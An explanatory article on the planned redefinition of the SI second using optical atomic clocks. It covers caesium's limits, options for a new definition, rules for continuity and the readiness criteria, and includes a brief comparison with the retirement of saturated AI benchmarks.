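# The redefinition of the SI second as a model for retiring saturated AI benchmarks

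## How can a clock be better than the definition of the second?

The International System of Units (SI), which almost every country uses, has defined the second since 1967 as the time a certain microwave radiation, characteristic of caesium-133, takes to complete 9 192 631 770 cycles. National laboratories put this definition into practice with caesium clocks, the best of which have an uncertainty of about one part in 10^16. Optical clocks, which use light instead of microwaves, overtook them in the past two decades and now have uncertainties at least a hundred times smaller. Metrologists, the scientists who maintain units and standards, therefore intend to redefine the second in terms of light, in 2030 at the earliest.

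A clock more accurate than the unit it measures sounds like a contradiction. Seeing why it isn't one takes some care with three terms.

### Definition, realisation and secondary representation

A definition is the exact statement that fixes a unit's size, and the second has had several. As Dimarcq, Gertsvolf and colleagues (2024) recount in *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second*, it was 1/86 400 of the mean solar day until astronomers found that the Earth's rotation varies unpredictably. In 1960 it became 1/31 556 925.9747 of the year 1900, and in 1967 a definition based on caesium replaced that. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the treaty conference that decides on units, last changed the wording in 2018. The current definition fixes the "unperturbed ground-state hyperfine transition frequency" of caesium-133 at 9 192 631 770 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

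A caesium atom at its lowest energy has two slightly different states, depending on how the magnetism of the nucleus lines up with that of the outermost electron. Microwaves of the right frequency move the atom from one state to the other, a change physicists call a transition. The number in the definition has no uncertainty, because people chose it. But the definition concerns an "unperturbed" atom, meaning one at rest, at absolute zero, with no electric or magnetic field around it, and no laboratory has such an atom.

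A laboratory has a realisation of the second, which is a physical device or procedure that produces the unit according to its definition, with some uncertainty. A caesium standard is a clock that does this with real caesium atoms, which are warm, moving and exposed to magnetic fields. Its operators estimate how far each disturbance shifts the frequency, correct for it, and state how wrong the corrections might be.

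A secondary representation of the second is a transition in an atom other than caesium that the international committees have approved for realizing the second, with a recommended frequency and uncertainty. The Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency (CCTF) revised these values in 2025. Its *Updates to the CIPM list of standard frequencies* (2025) covers eleven such transitions, of which ten are optical and one, in rubidium, is a microwave transition like caesium's.

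### What one part in 10^16 means

Relative uncertainty is the uncertainty divided by the value. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a clock whose rate is wrong by one part in 10^16 gains or loses about 3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) a year and would take about 320 million years to be off by one second. At one part in 10^18, the error is about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) a year, and the clock would take 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to be off by one second.

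These conversions illustrate the size of the numbers, though nobody runs a clock for that long. The uncertainty is an estimate of how far the clock's rate may be from the correct rate, and the true error can be smaller or somewhat larger.

### How the clocks work

Every atomic clock has an oscillator, which supplies the ticks, and a sample of atoms, which the clock uses to keep correcting the oscillator. In a caesium fountain, the best kind of caesium standard, lasers slow a cloud of atoms almost to a standstill and then toss it upward. The cloud passes through a microwave field, whose frequency the oscillator sets, on the way up and again about half a second later on the way down. The first pass puts each atom into an equal mixture of its two states. If the microwave frequency differs slightly from the atomic frequency, the microwaves and atoms drift out of phase during the flight by an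 angle of 2π × (microwave frequency − atomic frequency) × flight time. The second pass converts that angle into a change in the share of atoms that end up in each state. A detector measures the share, and the electronics use it to correct the microwave frequency.

An optical clock goes through much the same cycle with a laser as its oscillator. *Optical atomic clocks* (Fortier, Luiten and Margolis, 2026) divides the leading designs into two families, one that holds about ten thousand neutral atoms in a lattice of laser light and one that holds a single ion, an electrically charged atom, in an oscillating electric field. In both, the light cycles too fast for electronics to count, so the clock also needs a frequency comb, a laser that emits hundreds of thousands of evenly spaced frequencies at once. Like a train of gears, the comb divides the optical frequency down to one that ordinary counters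 can handle.

The higher frequency helps with noise, for a start. For a clock limited only by the randomness of quantum measurement, Fortier and colleagues give the relative instability after an averaging time τ as

1 / (2πν √(N T τ)),

where ν is the frequency of the transition, N the number of atoms and T the time the atoms spend in step with the oscillator in each cycle. Aluminium's clock transition, at 1.12 × 10^15 Hz, has about 122 000 times the frequency of caesium's. Take one atom of each and the same T, and the aluminium clock is 122 000 times steadier. Because averaging improves only with the square root of time, the lone caesium atom would need about 470 years to match one second of aluminium. Fountains get round this in part by using a great many atoms, and optical clocks fall short of the full gain because their lasers are noisy, but the advantage is real.

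A high frequency also reduces the relative effect of many disturbances. If a stray field shifts a transition by a thousandth of a hertz, the shift is one part in 10^13 for caesium and about two parts in 10^18 for strontium, at 429 × 10^12 Hz. Motion and gravity change all frequencies by the same proportion, so a higher frequency does not reduce their relative effect. Builders of optical clocks therefore have to cool the atoms to very low temperatures and know the height of the laboratory.

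### How accurate the clocks are now

The first practical caesium clock dates from 1955, and caesium fountain clocks have since improved on it about a millionfold. Optical clocks have surpassed the fountains and kept improving. Most of the figures below come from a survey of the best clocks in *Lu+ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit* (Arnold, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The last column is simple multiplication.

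| Clock | Year | Relative uncertainty | Possible error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best caesium fountains | today | about 1 × 10^-16 | 3 nanoseconds |
| Ytterbium lattice (NIST, US) | 2018 | 1.4 × 10^-18 | 44 picoseconds |
| Aluminium ion (NIST) | 2019 | 9.4 × 10^-19 | 30 picoseconds |
| Strontium lattice (JILA, US) | 2024 | 8.1 × 10^-19 | 26 picoseconds |
| Strontium ion (VTT MIKES, Finland) | 2025 | 7.9 × 10^-19 | 25 picoseconds |
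| Aluminium ion (NIST) | 2025 | 5.5 × 10^-19 | 17 picoseconds |
| Calcium ion, cooled with liquid nitrogen | 2026 | 4.4 × 10^-19 | 14 picoseconds |
| Lutetium ion (National University of Singapore) | 2026 | 1.2 × 10^-19 | 4 picoseconds |

The aluminium clock of 2025 shows how such a figure is calculated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traps one aluminium ion beside one magnesium ion. Aluminium is hard to cool and read out directly, so the clock uses the magnesium ion to do both, a design NIST had under development for 20 years. In *High-Stability Single-Ion Clock with 5.5×10^-19 Systematic Uncertainty*, Marshall, Rodriguez Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimated every effect they knew of that shifts the aluminium ion's frequency. The magnetic field lowers it by 6318 parts in 10^19, give or take 2.5, and the ion's residual motion lowers it by 115, give or take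 3.8. They also accounted for light from the cooling laser, heat radiation from the apparatus and several smaller effects. Altogether the ion runs slow by 6.5 parts in 10^16. This is more than the whole uncertainty of a good fountain, but it does no harm because the correction is known so well. The uncertainties, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, come to 5.5 parts in 10^19.

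Lutetium does better mainly because it is less easily disturbed. Room-temperature heat radiation shifts strontium's frequency by parts in 10^15 and lutetium's by about 1.4 parts in 10^18. Arnold and colleagues know the lutetium shift to one part in 10^19. They built two lutetium clocks, with evaluated uncertainties of 1.2 and 1.3 parts in 10^19. *New atomic clock breaks record for world's most accurate* (McRae, 2026) reported the record in the general press on 24 September 2026.

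A table of known effects cannot account for unknown ones, so the usual way to check a clock's claimed accuracy is to build a second clock and compare the two. After 200 hours the two lutetium clocks agreed to within the precision of the comparison, 5.7 parts in 10^19, which is about five times coarser than the claimed accuracy. Arnold and colleagues argue that nearly all the known shifts are too small to hide a larger error, so only an unknown effect common to both set-ups could undermine the result. Their argument is good but limited, because one group built both clocks and comparing them cannot reveal an error they share.

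### The limit that caesium sets

The figure of 5.5 parts in 10^19 measures how closely the clock's output matches the frequency of an undisturbed aluminium ion, not how well anyone knows that frequency in hertz.

A frequency in hertz is the number of cycles in one second, and the second has to come from caesium. If the caesium second is uncertain by one or two parts in 10^16, so is the count, however good the laser is. This limit shows in the frequencies recommended by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). BIPM's *Recommended values of standard frequencies* (2022) gave the strontium-87 transition as 429 228 004 229 872.99 Hz, with a relative uncertainty of 1.9 parts in 10^16, or about 0.08 Hz. The current value, in BIPM's *Recommended values of standard frequencies* (2026), took effect on 27 March 2026. It is 429 228 004 229 872.992 Hz, with a relative uncertainty of 1.7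 parts in 10^16, or about 0.07 Hz, and comes from a joint fit to 146 measurements.

The best strontium clock reproduces the frequency of its atoms to 8.1 parts in 10^19, or about a third of a millihertz. Its operators can therefore reproduce that frequency about 200 times more precisely than anyone can state it in hertz. Four years of work between the two lists reduced the official uncertainty by about a tenth.

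Long averaging helps a little. Over ten months, VTT MIKES in Finland compared its strontium-ion clock with International Atomic Time (TAI), the time scale that BIPM computes from clocks around the world, and reduced the uncertainty to 9.8 parts in 10^17. VTT's *Finnish optical clock sets new accuracy record* calls this a record and says the caesium clocks behind TAI set the limit. The Finnish clock's own uncertainty is more than a hundred times smaller.

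The most accurate clock in the world uses a lutetium ion, yet the 2025 list gives lutetium's frequency an uncertainty of 2.8 parts in 10^15, or about one hertz. This was the largest uncertainty of any entry in that update, and CCTF did not endorse lutetium as a secondary representation of the second. Few laboratories work with lutetium, so its link to caesium had received little attention. *Absolute frequency measurement of a 176Lu+ (3D1) standard against the NRC-FCs2 fountain* (2026) reduces the uncertainty tenfold, to 2.6 parts in 10^16. The caesium fountain now limits the measurement, as it already does for every other good optical clock.

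Physicists avoid the limit by measuring the ratio of two transition frequencies, which is a pure number. The ratio of ytterbium to strontium is about 1.207507, and it would be the same if the second were twice as long. To measure such a ratio, physicists lock the frequency comb to one clock, so that each of the comb's evenly spaced lines is a known multiple of that clock's frequency, apart from small offsets. The second clock's light falls close to one of these lines, and only the small difference between them has to be measured with a counter that runs on caesium seconds. If the difference is 10 million hertz and the counter is accurate to one part in 10^12, the error is a hundred-thousandth of a hertz, or about two parts in 10^20 of the optical frequency.

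In this way laboratories can compare clocks based on different atoms to parts in 10^18. Fortier and colleagues cite a frequency ratio between indium and ytterbium ions, measured at Germany's metrology institute PTB, with an uncertainty of 4.4 parts in 10^18. *Interspecies clock comparison below 5 × 10^-18 uncertainty with a transportable clock* (2026) describes another ratio with similar uncertainty, measured using a transportable clock.

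No clock is better than the definition of the second, which is exact. Optical clocks are better than any device that follows the definition, but as long as the definition names caesium, that advantage disappears when results are given in seconds or hertz. A strontium clock used as an official secondary representation delivers seconds uncertain by at least 1.7 parts in 10^16, roughly the same as a good caesium fountain. If the CGPM chose strontium for the new definition, strontium's frequency in hertz would become exact and caesium's would have the uncertainty instead.

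### Who needs a better second

Most people do not need a more accurate second. AIST's *1秒が変わる？* (2026), a public explainer from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, says readers will notice no change because the new second has to be continuous with the old one. Telephone networks, power grids and financial exchanges need clocks that agree to within 10 nanoseconds to 1 microsecond, according to a user survey from the winter of 2020–21 that Dimarcq and colleagues report. A clock with a rate error of one part in 10^14 takes more than eleven days to drift by 10 nanoseconds, and a fountain clock at one part in 10^16 takes three years. These users gain far more from a reliable signal than from two more digits of accuracy.

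Every SI base unit except the mole depends on the second through its definition. The metre is the distance light travels in a set fraction of a second, and the kilogram depends on the second less directly. AIST counts this dependence among the reasons to improve the second, but it is a weaker reason than it looks. Laboratories realise the kilogram to about one part in 10^8, so a second accurate to one part in 10^18 will not improve their mass measurements.

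Some scientists need the extra digits. Clocks run slower the deeper they sit in the Earth's gravity, and one centimetre of height changes the rate by about one part in 10^18. A good pair of optical clocks can therefore measure differences in height, which would help unify national height systems that disagree by several decimetres. Physicists also monitor the ratios between clock frequencies for slow drifts in the constants of nature or traces of dark matter. In the survey, respondents asked for future access to frequencies good to 10^-18 for positioning and real-time geodesy, and some wanted 10^-20.

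Dimarcq and colleagues list much of this research among the benefits of a redefinition. This is only partly fair, because comparing two optical clocks gives a ratio, which works equally well under either definition. The research would gain indirectly, from better links between laboratories and better time signals. The direct gain would go to those who must deliver actual seconds, namely the national metrology institutes and the bureau that computes TAI from some 450 clocks in nearly 85 laboratories. The bureau also computes Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the civil time scale derived from TAI. The institutes and the bureau currently steer world time with both caesium fountains and optical clocks, and caesium limits how accurately any of these clocks can realise the second.

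### The same problem with tests of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also outgrown some of the instruments used to measure them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score is often the percentage of answers a system gets right. As systems improve, their scores cluster near the highest attainable score, which may be less than 100 per cent if the answer key contains mistakes. A benchmark that no longer separates the best systems for this reason is saturated. Researchers then usually replace it with a harder one without measuring how scores on the two relate, so results a few years apart may have no common scale. Metrologists are preparing to replace the caesium second while keeping old and new measurements comparable, and the question here is how much of their procedure can serve as a model for retiring saturated benchmarks. The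 main obstacle is that a transition in strontium is, as far as anyone can tell, the same in every laboratory and every year, while the difficulty of a test depends on who takes it and what they have already seen.

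## How is the new second kept the same length as the old one?

Every definition of the second contains a chosen number that sets the second's length. When metrologists replace a definition, they choose the new number so that the new second agrees with the old one to within the uncertainty of the best devices that realised the old one. They call this requirement continuity. Lodewyck (2019), in *On a definition of the SI second*, makes continuity one of two conditions that any definition must meet. The other is that laboratories can build a device that produces the unit.

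Laboratories can measure the old second only with imperfect clocks, so a mismatch too small for those clocks to detect will always remain between the old second and the new one. Based on published measurements, the mismatch for the coming change will probably be a few nanoseconds a year.

### Where caesium's number came from

The second that the CGPM adopted in 1960 was a fraction of the year 1900, which nobody can time again. Astronomers instead measured the unit by tracking the Moon, whose path across the stars they could calculate in advance. Between 1955 and 1958, William Markowitz and R. Glenn Hall photographed the Moon at the US Naval Observatory while Louis Essen and Jack Parry ran a caesium clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Radio time signals connected the two sites. *Frequency of Cesium in Terms of Ephemeris Time* (1958) reported a caesium frequency of 9 192 631 770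 cycles per astronomical second, give or take 20.

That uncertainty is 2.2 parts in 10^9, or about 70 milliseconds a year, and most of it came from the difficulty of measuring the Moon's position. When the CGPM adopted the number in 1967, caesium's frequency became exact, and the uncertainty now applied to the length of the astronomical second. If the true value had been 9 192 631 780, the atomic second would have been permanently about one part in 10^9 shorter than the second it replaced. The change would still have satisfied continuity, since nobody could realise the astronomical second any better.

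### One atom or several

Dimarcq and colleagues set out three options for the next definition. In option 1 the CGPM would put a single optical transition in caesium's place, so that the definition reads

ν = N Hz,

where ν is the frequency of the chosen transition and N is an exact number. Laboratories would carry on much as they do now. Anyone with a clock based on the chosen atom could realise the second with no uncertainty beyond the clock's own, and other transitions, including caesium's, would serve as secondary representations.

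Choosing the atom is difficult because several optical transitions now perform about equally well, whereas caesium had no serious rival in 1967. A clock based on a different atom may also overtake the chosen one within a few years. Dimarcq and colleagues also worry that laboratories would concentrate on the chosen atom and neglect the rest.

Option 2 avoids the choice by using several transitions at once. The CGPM would fix the weighted geometric mean of their frequencies:

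ν₁^w₁ × ν₂^w₂ × … × νₙ^wₙ = N Hz.

The weights w add up to 1 and are exact numbers, like N. A geometric mean responds only to proportional changes in the frequencies, whereas a simple average would give aluminium more influence than strontium just because aluminium's frequency is 2.6 times as high. If a transition has a weight of 0.5, a change of two parts in 10^18 in its frequency moves the geometric mean by one part in 10^18, however high the frequency is. Option 1 is the special case in which one transition has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0.

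Option 2 has two versions. In option 2a, the weights are permanent. In option 2b, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which prepares the CGPM's decisions, could revise the weights and N as clocks improve, under rules the CGPM would adopt beforehand.

Somebody still has to set the weights, and that could itself become a political quarrel. Lodewyck and Ido (2025), in *Properties of a definition of the SI second*, propose making each weight proportional to 1/u², where u is the typical uncertainty of clocks based on that transition. A transition whose clocks are twice as uncertain gets a quarter of the weight. They estimate u from published frequency ratios, so a laboratory's claims about its own clock count only if the clock has taken part in comparisons. With the measurements behind the CIPM's 2021 list, the weights would be 0.55 for ytterbium, 0.25 for aluminium, 0.17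 for strontium-87, 0.03 for two other transitions combined, and 0.0006 for caesium.

With those weights, N would be about 607.7 × 10^12, and no atom has a transition at that frequency. Dimarcq and colleagues count this as a weakness, along with the difficulty of explaining such a definition to the public and possible conflicts with national laws on time. They also point out that if clocks improve for only one of the transitions, the SI second benefits only partly.

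Lodewyck (2024), in *A definition of the SI second based on several optical transitions*, expects option 2 to make agreement easier, because it doesn't require choosing one atom over the others. But in June 2025 there was still no consensus on either the option or the atom, according to CIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting* (2025), and Dimarcq told the committee that option 2 would not be ready before 2030.

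### Why a fundamental constant will not do

Option 3 would fix a fundamental constant, such as the mass of the electron:

m_e = M kg.

A mass can define a unit of time because the SI already gives exact values to the speed of light c and the Planck constant h, which relates energy to frequency. The relation h × ν_e = m_e × c² turns the electron's mass into a frequency ν_e of about 1.2 × 10^20 Hz, so fixing one fixes the other. The CGPM could instead fix the Rydberg frequency, which sets the scale of the frequencies that atoms absorb and emit. It equals α²ν_e/2, where α, the fine-structure constant, is a pure number close to 1/137. The two choices would give different units, because α has to be measured and can't be set by definition.

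This option would base the second on fundamental constants, as the kilogram, the ampere and the kelvin have been since 2019. But no experiment relates the electron's mass or the Rydberg frequency to the caesium frequency accurately enough to keep the second the same length. The last column of the table below converts each relative uncertainty into time gained or lost over a year.

| Link to the old second | Relative uncertainty | Possible mismatch after a year |
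|---|---|---|
| Caesium to the astronomical second (1958) | 2.2 × 10^-9 | 69 milliseconds |
| Electron mass to caesium | 3.0 × 10^-10 | 9 milliseconds |
| Rydberg frequency to caesium | 1.9 × 10^-12 | 60 microseconds |
| Strontium to caesium | 1.9 × 10^-16 | 6 nanoseconds |

Replacing a unit's definition without changing the unit's size gets harder as the devices that realise it improve. A good caesium fountain realises the present second to about 3 nanoseconds a year. A new second defined by fixing the Rydberg frequency would match the present one four orders of magnitude less closely than that, and one defined by fixing the electron's mass six orders less closely. Either would have been an excellent match in 1967, when the old second was itself uncertain by tens of milliseconds a year.

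The damage would also last. Strontium clocks would still agree with each other to parts in 10^18, but nobody could state their frequency in hertz to better than parts in 10^12.

Lodewyck argues that options 1 and 2 are less arbitrary than they look beside option 3. A transition's frequency equals the Rydberg frequency times a factor that depends only on pure numbers such as α, so fixing that frequency fixes a combination of fundamental constants. Physicists can't calculate the factor to the accuracy of the best clocks, even for hydrogen, the simplest atom. Option 3 has to wait until they can, much as the kilogram's redefinition had to wait until experiments could realise the unit well enough from the Planck constant. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Realization of the SI Second Defined by Geometric Mean* that the CCTF's discussions now concentrate on options 1 and 2.

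### The rule for the new number

Lodewyck and Ido give a single rule for N that covers both remaining options. It uses the recommended frequency of each transition, which is the best available estimate of that frequency in hertz. Write N_i for the recommended frequency of transition i, and ρ_ik for the ratio of the frequency of transition i to that of transition k. Because the weights add up to 1, any frequency ν_i equals the product of the factors (ρ_ik × ν_k)^w_k over all the transitions k in the definition. The definition says that the ν_k^w_k multiply to N hertz, which leaves

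N_i = N × Π ρ_ik^w_k,

where Π means that one multiplies over every k. The ratios in this formula are best estimates from a joint fit to all the published measurements.

Now let the CGPM change the weights from w to w′. Continuity requires the recommended frequency of transition i to be the same just after the change as just before it. Setting the two expressions for N_i equal and solving for the new number N′ gives

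N′ = N × Π ρ_ik^(w_k − w′_k),

with the product running over every transition in either definition.

The result doesn't depend on which transition is chosen as i. Using transition j instead would multiply the right-hand side by ρ_ji raised to the sum of the differences w_k − w′_k. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so that sum is zero and the extra factor is 1. A number that keeps one recommended frequency unchanged therefore keeps all of them unchanged, so no laboratory has to alter the frequency it uses for its clock on the day of the switch.

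The rule works because, according to the standard theory of particle physics, the ratio of two transition frequencies is the same everywhere and at all times, so laboratories can measure the ratio before the switch and rely on it afterwards.

### What happens to caesium

Take option 1 with strontium. Caesium's weight goes from 1 to 0 and strontium's from 0 to 1, and the rule reduces to

N′ = 9 192 631 770 × (strontium frequency ÷ caesium frequency).

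The strontium frequency is about 46 692.6137 times the caesium frequency. Multiplying all the known digits of this ratio by caesium's 9 192 631 770 Hz gives 429 228 004 229 872.992 Hz, the frequency that the current list already recommends for strontium. The CGPM would declare this value exact.

The best value for caesium's frequency would still be 9 192 631 770 Hz, but it would no longer be exact. Its relative uncertainty would be that of the measured ratio, which Dimarcq and colleagues give as 1.9 parts in 10^16. For caesium, that is about 1.7 millionths of a hertz. Neither atom would have changed, and physicists would know the ratio as precisely as before.

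The same figure, 1.9 parts in 10^16, gives the size of the hidden step, meaning the undetected difference in length between the new second and the old. It amounts to about 6 nanoseconds a year. After the switch, world time would run very slightly faster or slower than under a perfect realisation of the old definition, but clocks wouldn't jump on the day. Since the figure is a standard uncertainty, roughly the typical size of an error, the true step could well be half or twice as large. Even so, it would be some ten million times smaller than the one the CGPM risked in 1967.

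The estimate is probably cautious. The uncertainty in the 2026 list, 1.7 parts in 10^16, would make the step about 5 nanoseconds a year. Lodewyck and Ido calculate a caesium uncertainty of only 9.6 parts in 10^17, or 3 nanoseconds a year, from the data behind the 2021 list. The official figures are about twice as large, most likely because the committees add safety margins to what laboratories publish.

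Before any redefinition, Dimarcq and colleagues want at least three independent measurements that link the optical transitions to caesium with uncertainties below 3 parts in 10^16. In 2022, they judged this condition 90 to 100 per cent fulfilled. *⁸⁸Sr⁺ optical clock with 7.9×10⁻¹⁹ systematic uncertainty* (2025) reports a ten-month Finnish measurement of the strontium ion that beat the uncertainty target by a factor of three.

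Later measurements might reveal the step. If physicists built better caesium clocks and measured the ratio again, they might find that caesium's frequency is 9 192 631 770.000 002 Hz. The CIPM would then publish the new value for caesium and leave the second unchanged. But few laboratories will have much reason to build such clocks once caesium no longer defines the unit, so the step may never be detected.

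### Sharing the uncertainty among several atoms

Under option 2, no transition has an exact frequency in hertz, and each carries part of the uncertainty. Suppose the definition uses only strontium, weighted 0.4, and ytterbium, weighted 0.6, and the ytterbium/strontium frequency ratio has an uncertainty of 5 parts in 10^18. This uncertainty is realistic, since *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (Aeppli, 2025) reports smaller ones for aluminium, ytterbium and strontium.

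Let s and y be the relative errors in the recommended frequencies of strontium and ytterbium, and r the relative error in the ratio. Two conditions tie them together:

y − s = r and 0.4s + 0.6y = 0.

The first equation holds because the two recommended frequencies must reproduce the measured ratio, and the second because their weighted mean must equal N exactly. Solving them gives s = −0.6r and y = 0.4r. When r is 5 parts in 10^18, strontium's recommended frequency is uncertain by 3 parts in 10^18 and ytterbium's by 2. Each transition's uncertainty is proportional to the other's weight, so the transition with more weight has less uncertainty.

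A laboratory must combine this uncertainty with that of its own clock by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the clock's own uncertainty is 2 parts in 10^18, the total is 3.6 parts in 10^18 for a strontium clock and 2.8 for a ytterbium clock. If strontium alone defined the second, the totals would be 2 for the strontium clock and 5.4 for the ytterbium clock. Option 2 therefore makes the total uncertainty slightly worse for laboratories whose atom would have been chosen and considerably better for the others.

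Lodewyck and Ido's simulation with the 2021 data shows the same pattern for more atoms. The table gives the uncertainty of each recommended frequency, in parts in 10^18, under four definitions, excluding the uncertainty of the clocks themselves.

| Transition | Caesium defines the second | Ytterbium defines it | Strontium defines it | Weighted mean defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
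| Ytterbium | 96 | 0 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Aluminium ion | 96 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Strontium | 96 | 6.6 | 0 | 5.1 |

The three right-hand columns differ by only a few parts in 10^18, and all of them are much better than the first for every optical clock. Caesium's value is 96 in all three. The choice between options 1 and 2 therefore barely affects the continuity of the coming change, because the weak link to caesium accounts for most of the hidden step either way.

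A laboratory with several clocks can do better than the last column suggests, but how much better depends on how it combines them. Fang and colleagues compare two methods for a definition with three equally weighted transitions. One method multiplies the three frequencies together, as the definition does, and needs no recommended frequencies. If each clock has an uncertainty of u, the result has an uncertainty of 0.58u. The other converts each clock's output into seconds separately and averages the results, giving poorer clocks less weight. If the recommended frequencies also have an uncertainty of u, the result has an uncertainty of 0.82u.

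The ranking reverses when one clock is much worse than the others. With one clock at 10u, Fang and colleagues' formulas give 3.4u for the first method, because the bad clock keeps its full third of the weight, and about 1.0u for the second. The roadmap therefore somewhat overstates how hard it would be for a single institute to realise option 2. An institute can do without the whole set of clocks if it has good ratios from elsewhere and uses them carefully.

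### New measurements and new definitions

The frequency values that laboratories use will keep changing after the switch, but this does not change the second itself. Lodewyck and Ido explain the difference with a graph. Its horizontal axis is the frequency of one transition in hertz, and its vertical axis is the frequency of another. The definition is plotted as all the pairs of values that satisfy it. For option 1 these form a vertical line, because one frequency is fixed and the other can take any value. For option 2 they form a gentle curve. The measured ratio of the two frequencies is a line through the origin with a slope equal to that ratio. The recommended frequencies are given by the point where this line crosses the definition.

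A better measurement of the ratio tilts the second line slightly, which moves the crossing point along the definition but leaves the definition fixed. If a new measurement raised the ytterbium–strontium ratio by 5 parts in 10^18 in the example above, the CIPM would lower strontium's recommended frequency by 3 parts in 10^18 and raise ytterbium's by 2. The weighted mean would still be N, because 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0. The CIPM already makes revisions like this every few years under the caesium definition, and nobody regards them as redefinitions.

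In a redefinition, the ratio line stays in place and the line representing the definition rotates around the point where the two cross. The recommended frequencies stay the same, but their uncertainties change. Under option 1, the definition line turns from vertical to horizontal, and the uncertainty moves from the new reference atom to the old one. If strontium replaced caesium, for example, the uncertainty would move from strontium to caesium.

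### Is a revisable definition still a definition?

The physicist Patrick Gill raised the idea of a second based on many atoms before Lodewyck worked it out. In a passage that Lodewyck quotes, Gill also objected that the unit would rest on "an aggregation of values for different systems, with little physical significance" and would change whenever somebody improved one of the values.

The second half of this objection doesn't hold for option 2a, whose definition fixes the weights and N and contains no measured ratios. Lodewyck imagines sending an extraterrestrial civilisation the list of transitions, the weights and N. Its scientists could build the clocks and realise our second, perhaps better than we can, without any of our measurements. Laboratories need measured ratios only when they lack some of the clocks. Similarly, operators of a caesium clock need to know how strongly heat radiation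 disturbs the atom, although the present definition doesn't mention that quantity.

The objection has more force against option 2b, because its weights and N do change. Every revision brings a new hidden step. With two transitions, the size of the step is the amount of weight moved times the uncertainty of the ratio. Moving a tenth of the weight from strontium to ytterbium, with a ratio known to 5 parts in 10^18, would change the second by about 5 parts in 10^19. Replacing strontium with ytterbium altogether, as option 1 would require, would risk a change of the full 5 parts in 10^18. Small steps can add up, though, and after many revisions the second might have drifted from its original length.

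To limit the drift, Lodewyck proposes that the CIPM change the weights only when the variance of the resulting step (the square of its typical size) has fallen by a set factor, say to half that of the step before. The variances of all the steps would then add up to at most twice the first, so the typical total drift would never exceed about 1.4 times the typical size of the first step. In Lodewyck's simulations, the unit wandered without settling when the weights changed at random and the clocks didn't improve, but it converged quickly when the clocks did improve.

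Lodewyck concludes from this that "in essence, the unit is not changing". On this view, the real second is the value to which the revisions converge, and each published version approximates it. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A definition is supposed to fix the exact length of a second, and nobody can state the limiting value today because it depends on future measurements. The current weights and the current N do define a unit exactly at any given moment, so option 2b is better described as a series of definitions with an agreed procedure for moving from one to the next.

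Whether that is acceptable depends largely on authority and law. The CGPM would hand part of its power over the unit to the CIPM. Most countries base their legal time on UTC and hence on the second, and Lodewyck accepts that governments would have to check whether their laws allow a definition that changes by itself. Dimarcq and colleagues add that such a definition departs from the principle, adopted for the whole SI in 2019, that defining constants stay fixed.

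The alternatives also have drawbacks. If the new definition is permanent and clocks keep improving, the second will again fall behind the best clocks, which was the reason for changing it. If the CGPM instead redefines it from scratch every decade or two, negotiations will be almost constant, and each change of atom will bring a larger step than a small shift of weights would. The case for option 2b thus depends on how fast clocks keep improving. Caesium clocks remained the best for some forty years after 1967, and if the next choice lasted as long, there would be little need for a revisable definition.

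These calculations assume that the stated uncertainties of the ratios are right. If physicists have overlooked an error in strontium clocks, option 1 with strontium passes all of it on to the second, while option 1 with another atom is unaffected. Option 2 passes on only a fraction of it, but is exposed to errors in every transition it includes. Overlooked errors are a real risk. In October 2026 the CGPM noted "noticeable inconsistencies" in some comparisons of optical clocks and in the worldwide set of frequency ratios, according to *Yb/Sr optical clock comparison at 2.08E-18 uncertainty over a 1350-km fiber link* (2026).

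## Which clock comparisons must succeed before the switch?

Before the CGPM gives up caesium, metrologists have to show that optical clocks are as accurate as their builders say. A clock's error budget can't show this by itself, because it lists only known disturbances. In 2022 the strontium clock at PTB in Germany had a stated uncertainty of 3 parts in 10^18. *International Optical Clock Comparison Using the European Optical Fiber Network* (Pizzocaro, Zyskind and colleagues, 2026) reports that during measurements the next year, a problem with the clock's laser probably lowered its frequency by several parts in 10^17, at least ten times the stated uncertainty. Nobody could correct the data afterwards, so the paper leaves that clock's ratios out of its results.

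Comparing clocks built by different people can reveal errors. If both clocks use the same transition, the ratio of their frequencies should be exactly 1, and any other result means that at least one clock is wrong. If they use different transitions, theory can't predict the ratio accurately enough to be useful, but two institutes that measure it should get the same number. Two strontium clocks can agree and still both be wrong, for instance if their operators rely on the same faulty figure for the effect of heat on strontium. Comparing them with an aluminium clock, which reacts differently to heat, would probably reveal the mistake.

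### Eight criteria and six conditions

Before the definition changes, metrologists must meet all eight mandatory criteria that Dimarcq and colleagues list. The table gives the main requirement of each criterion and the CCTF task force's estimates of how far metrologists had met it in 2022 and in November 2024. The 2024 estimates come from Weyers's *Fulfillment for the Redefinition of the SI Second*, which reports little progress since 2022.

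| Criterion | Main requirement | 2022 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error budgets | Uncertainties of about 2 × 10^-18 or less for three clocks with the same transition at different institutes, and for clocks with three different transitions | 30–50% | 30–50% |
| Agreement between clocks | Three same-transition comparisons between institutes, and five ratios of different transitions that at least two institutes have each measured, all agreeing at about 5 × 10^-18 | under 30% | under 30% |
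| Continuity with caesium | Three independent measurements against caesium, each uncertain by less than 3 × 10^-16 | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Contributions to TAI | Three optical calibrations every month for a year, from a set of at least five clocks, each uncertain by about 2 × 10^-16 or less | 30–50% | 30–50% |
| Means of comparison | Lasting links or transportable clocks, uncertain by less than 5 × 10^-18, over distances up to about 1000 km | 50–70% | under 70% |
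| Gravity | Gravitational potential known well enough at each clock | 70–90% | 70–90% |
| Room for improvement | Seconds 10 to 100 times more accurate soon after the change, and better ones later | 100% | 90–100% |
| Access | Clear instructions, access for institutes and demanding users, and a continuing role for caesium clocks | 70–90% | 70–90% |

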